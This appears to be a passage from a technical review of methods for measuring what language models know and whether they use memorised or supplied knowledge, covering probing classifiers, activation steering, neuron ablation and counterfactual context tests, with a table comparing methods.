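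Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested a related kind of classifier, which separates true statements from false ones. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random true statement above a random false one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

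Classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. Their performance fell as the text became less predictable to the model, even though the researchers trained new classifiers on the altered text. It also fell on exam questions that the model had answered correctly before they were altered. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true was even more fragile.

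Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar phrasing. Part of the decline may have a simpler cause, since a typo can garble the name a fact depends on and a translation can be wrong. They didn't test ordinary, fluent paraphrases, so the results don't show how these classifiers would handle them.

Two studies from late 2026 use classifiers to measure whether a model knows a fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could separate known from unknown facts before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.890 for the larger Gemma-4-31B. Question length and the subject's popularity were poor predictors, with AUCs of 0.60 or below. But the unknown facts were those the model got wrong in all eight attempts, and the comparison left out facts it sometimes gets right,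 which are probably the most sensitive to wording.

*LUMOS* (2026) instead trains a classifier on questions paired with right or wrong answers, and uses the classifier's average score for right answers as a measure of stored knowledge. That average should be reported with the average for wrong answers, because a classifier that rates almost every answer as right would also have a high average for right answers.

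### Testing whether a model uses what it stores

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a classifier of this kind shows that information is present in a model's internal states, but not whether the model uses it. To test use, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* does this by altering a model's internal state. The researchers averaged the state at the end of a bare question, and again at the end of the same question after a false passage. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a direction v, which they added to the state h in new conflict prompts:

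h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards its memorised answer, and a negative α towards the answer in the passage. On one dataset, a positive α raised the share of memorised answers from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma-2-9B and from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A control direction made from a random split hardly changed either rate.

The same direction, without refitting, raised Llama's rate of memorised answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on a second dataset, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on a third. A direction fitted on one-sentence conflicts also worked on longer passages, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one wording. However, pushing Llama towards memory lowered its accuracy on questions it had always answered correctly without a false passage, by 2 to 19 points depending on the dataset. The experiment shows that this direction can change the source of an answer, but a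 different mechanism may normally determine the source.

Interventions can also give weaker results than a summary suggests. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 hold back copying from the context. Replacing these neurons' activations with their average values changed only 0.4% of memorised answers to in-context answers, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The effect was clearer for answers that had matched neither source, of which 2.5% became in-context answers, compared with 0.3% for random neurons.

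Researchers can test whether a model uses supplied text, without access to its internals, by changing that text. If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, they can replace London with Madrid and then with Lisbon. If the answer changes to match each time, the text is determining the answer. This test still needs several wordings of the question, because a model may follow the text with one wording and ignore it with another.

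### Choosing a method

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Where wording still matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking statements | Whether the model prefers the right answer on a list | Probabilities for text the researcher supplies | Templates and names of the answers |
| Existing sentences | Whether the model can complete a fact in context | Probabilities or written answers | The sentence and its clues |
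| Embedding prediction | The likely result of asking the model | Written answers for a sample | Prompts used to make the labels |
| Activation classifier | Information linked to truth, knowledge or source | Internal states | Prompts used for training |
| Changing internal states | Whether a state can affect the answer | Ability to alter internal states | Prompts used to find and test the state |

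For a closed model that returns only text, the designer still has to ask questions in several wordings. Embedding prediction can extend the results to more facts, and changing the supplied text can show whether the model uses that text. With an open model, ranking statements over five templates is a good default for testing memorised knowledge. In a conflict test on an open model, the designer can add an activation classifier, but should confirm its findings by changing the model's internal state.

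For large test suites, ranking statements works well for comparing open models on thousands of facts, and embedding prediction can help search hundreds of thousands of facts for likely gaps. Neither method is precise enough to compare individual facts.

A single high-stakes question needs direct testing. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model will take a drug's maximum dose from the current guideline rather than an older figure it has memorised. The tester should change the dose in the guideline, ask for it in many wordings, and check that every answer matches the changed text. Even 20 correct answers to 20 randomly chosen wordings would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. If that is too high, the hospital should use ordinary software instead of the model to copy the dose from the guideline.
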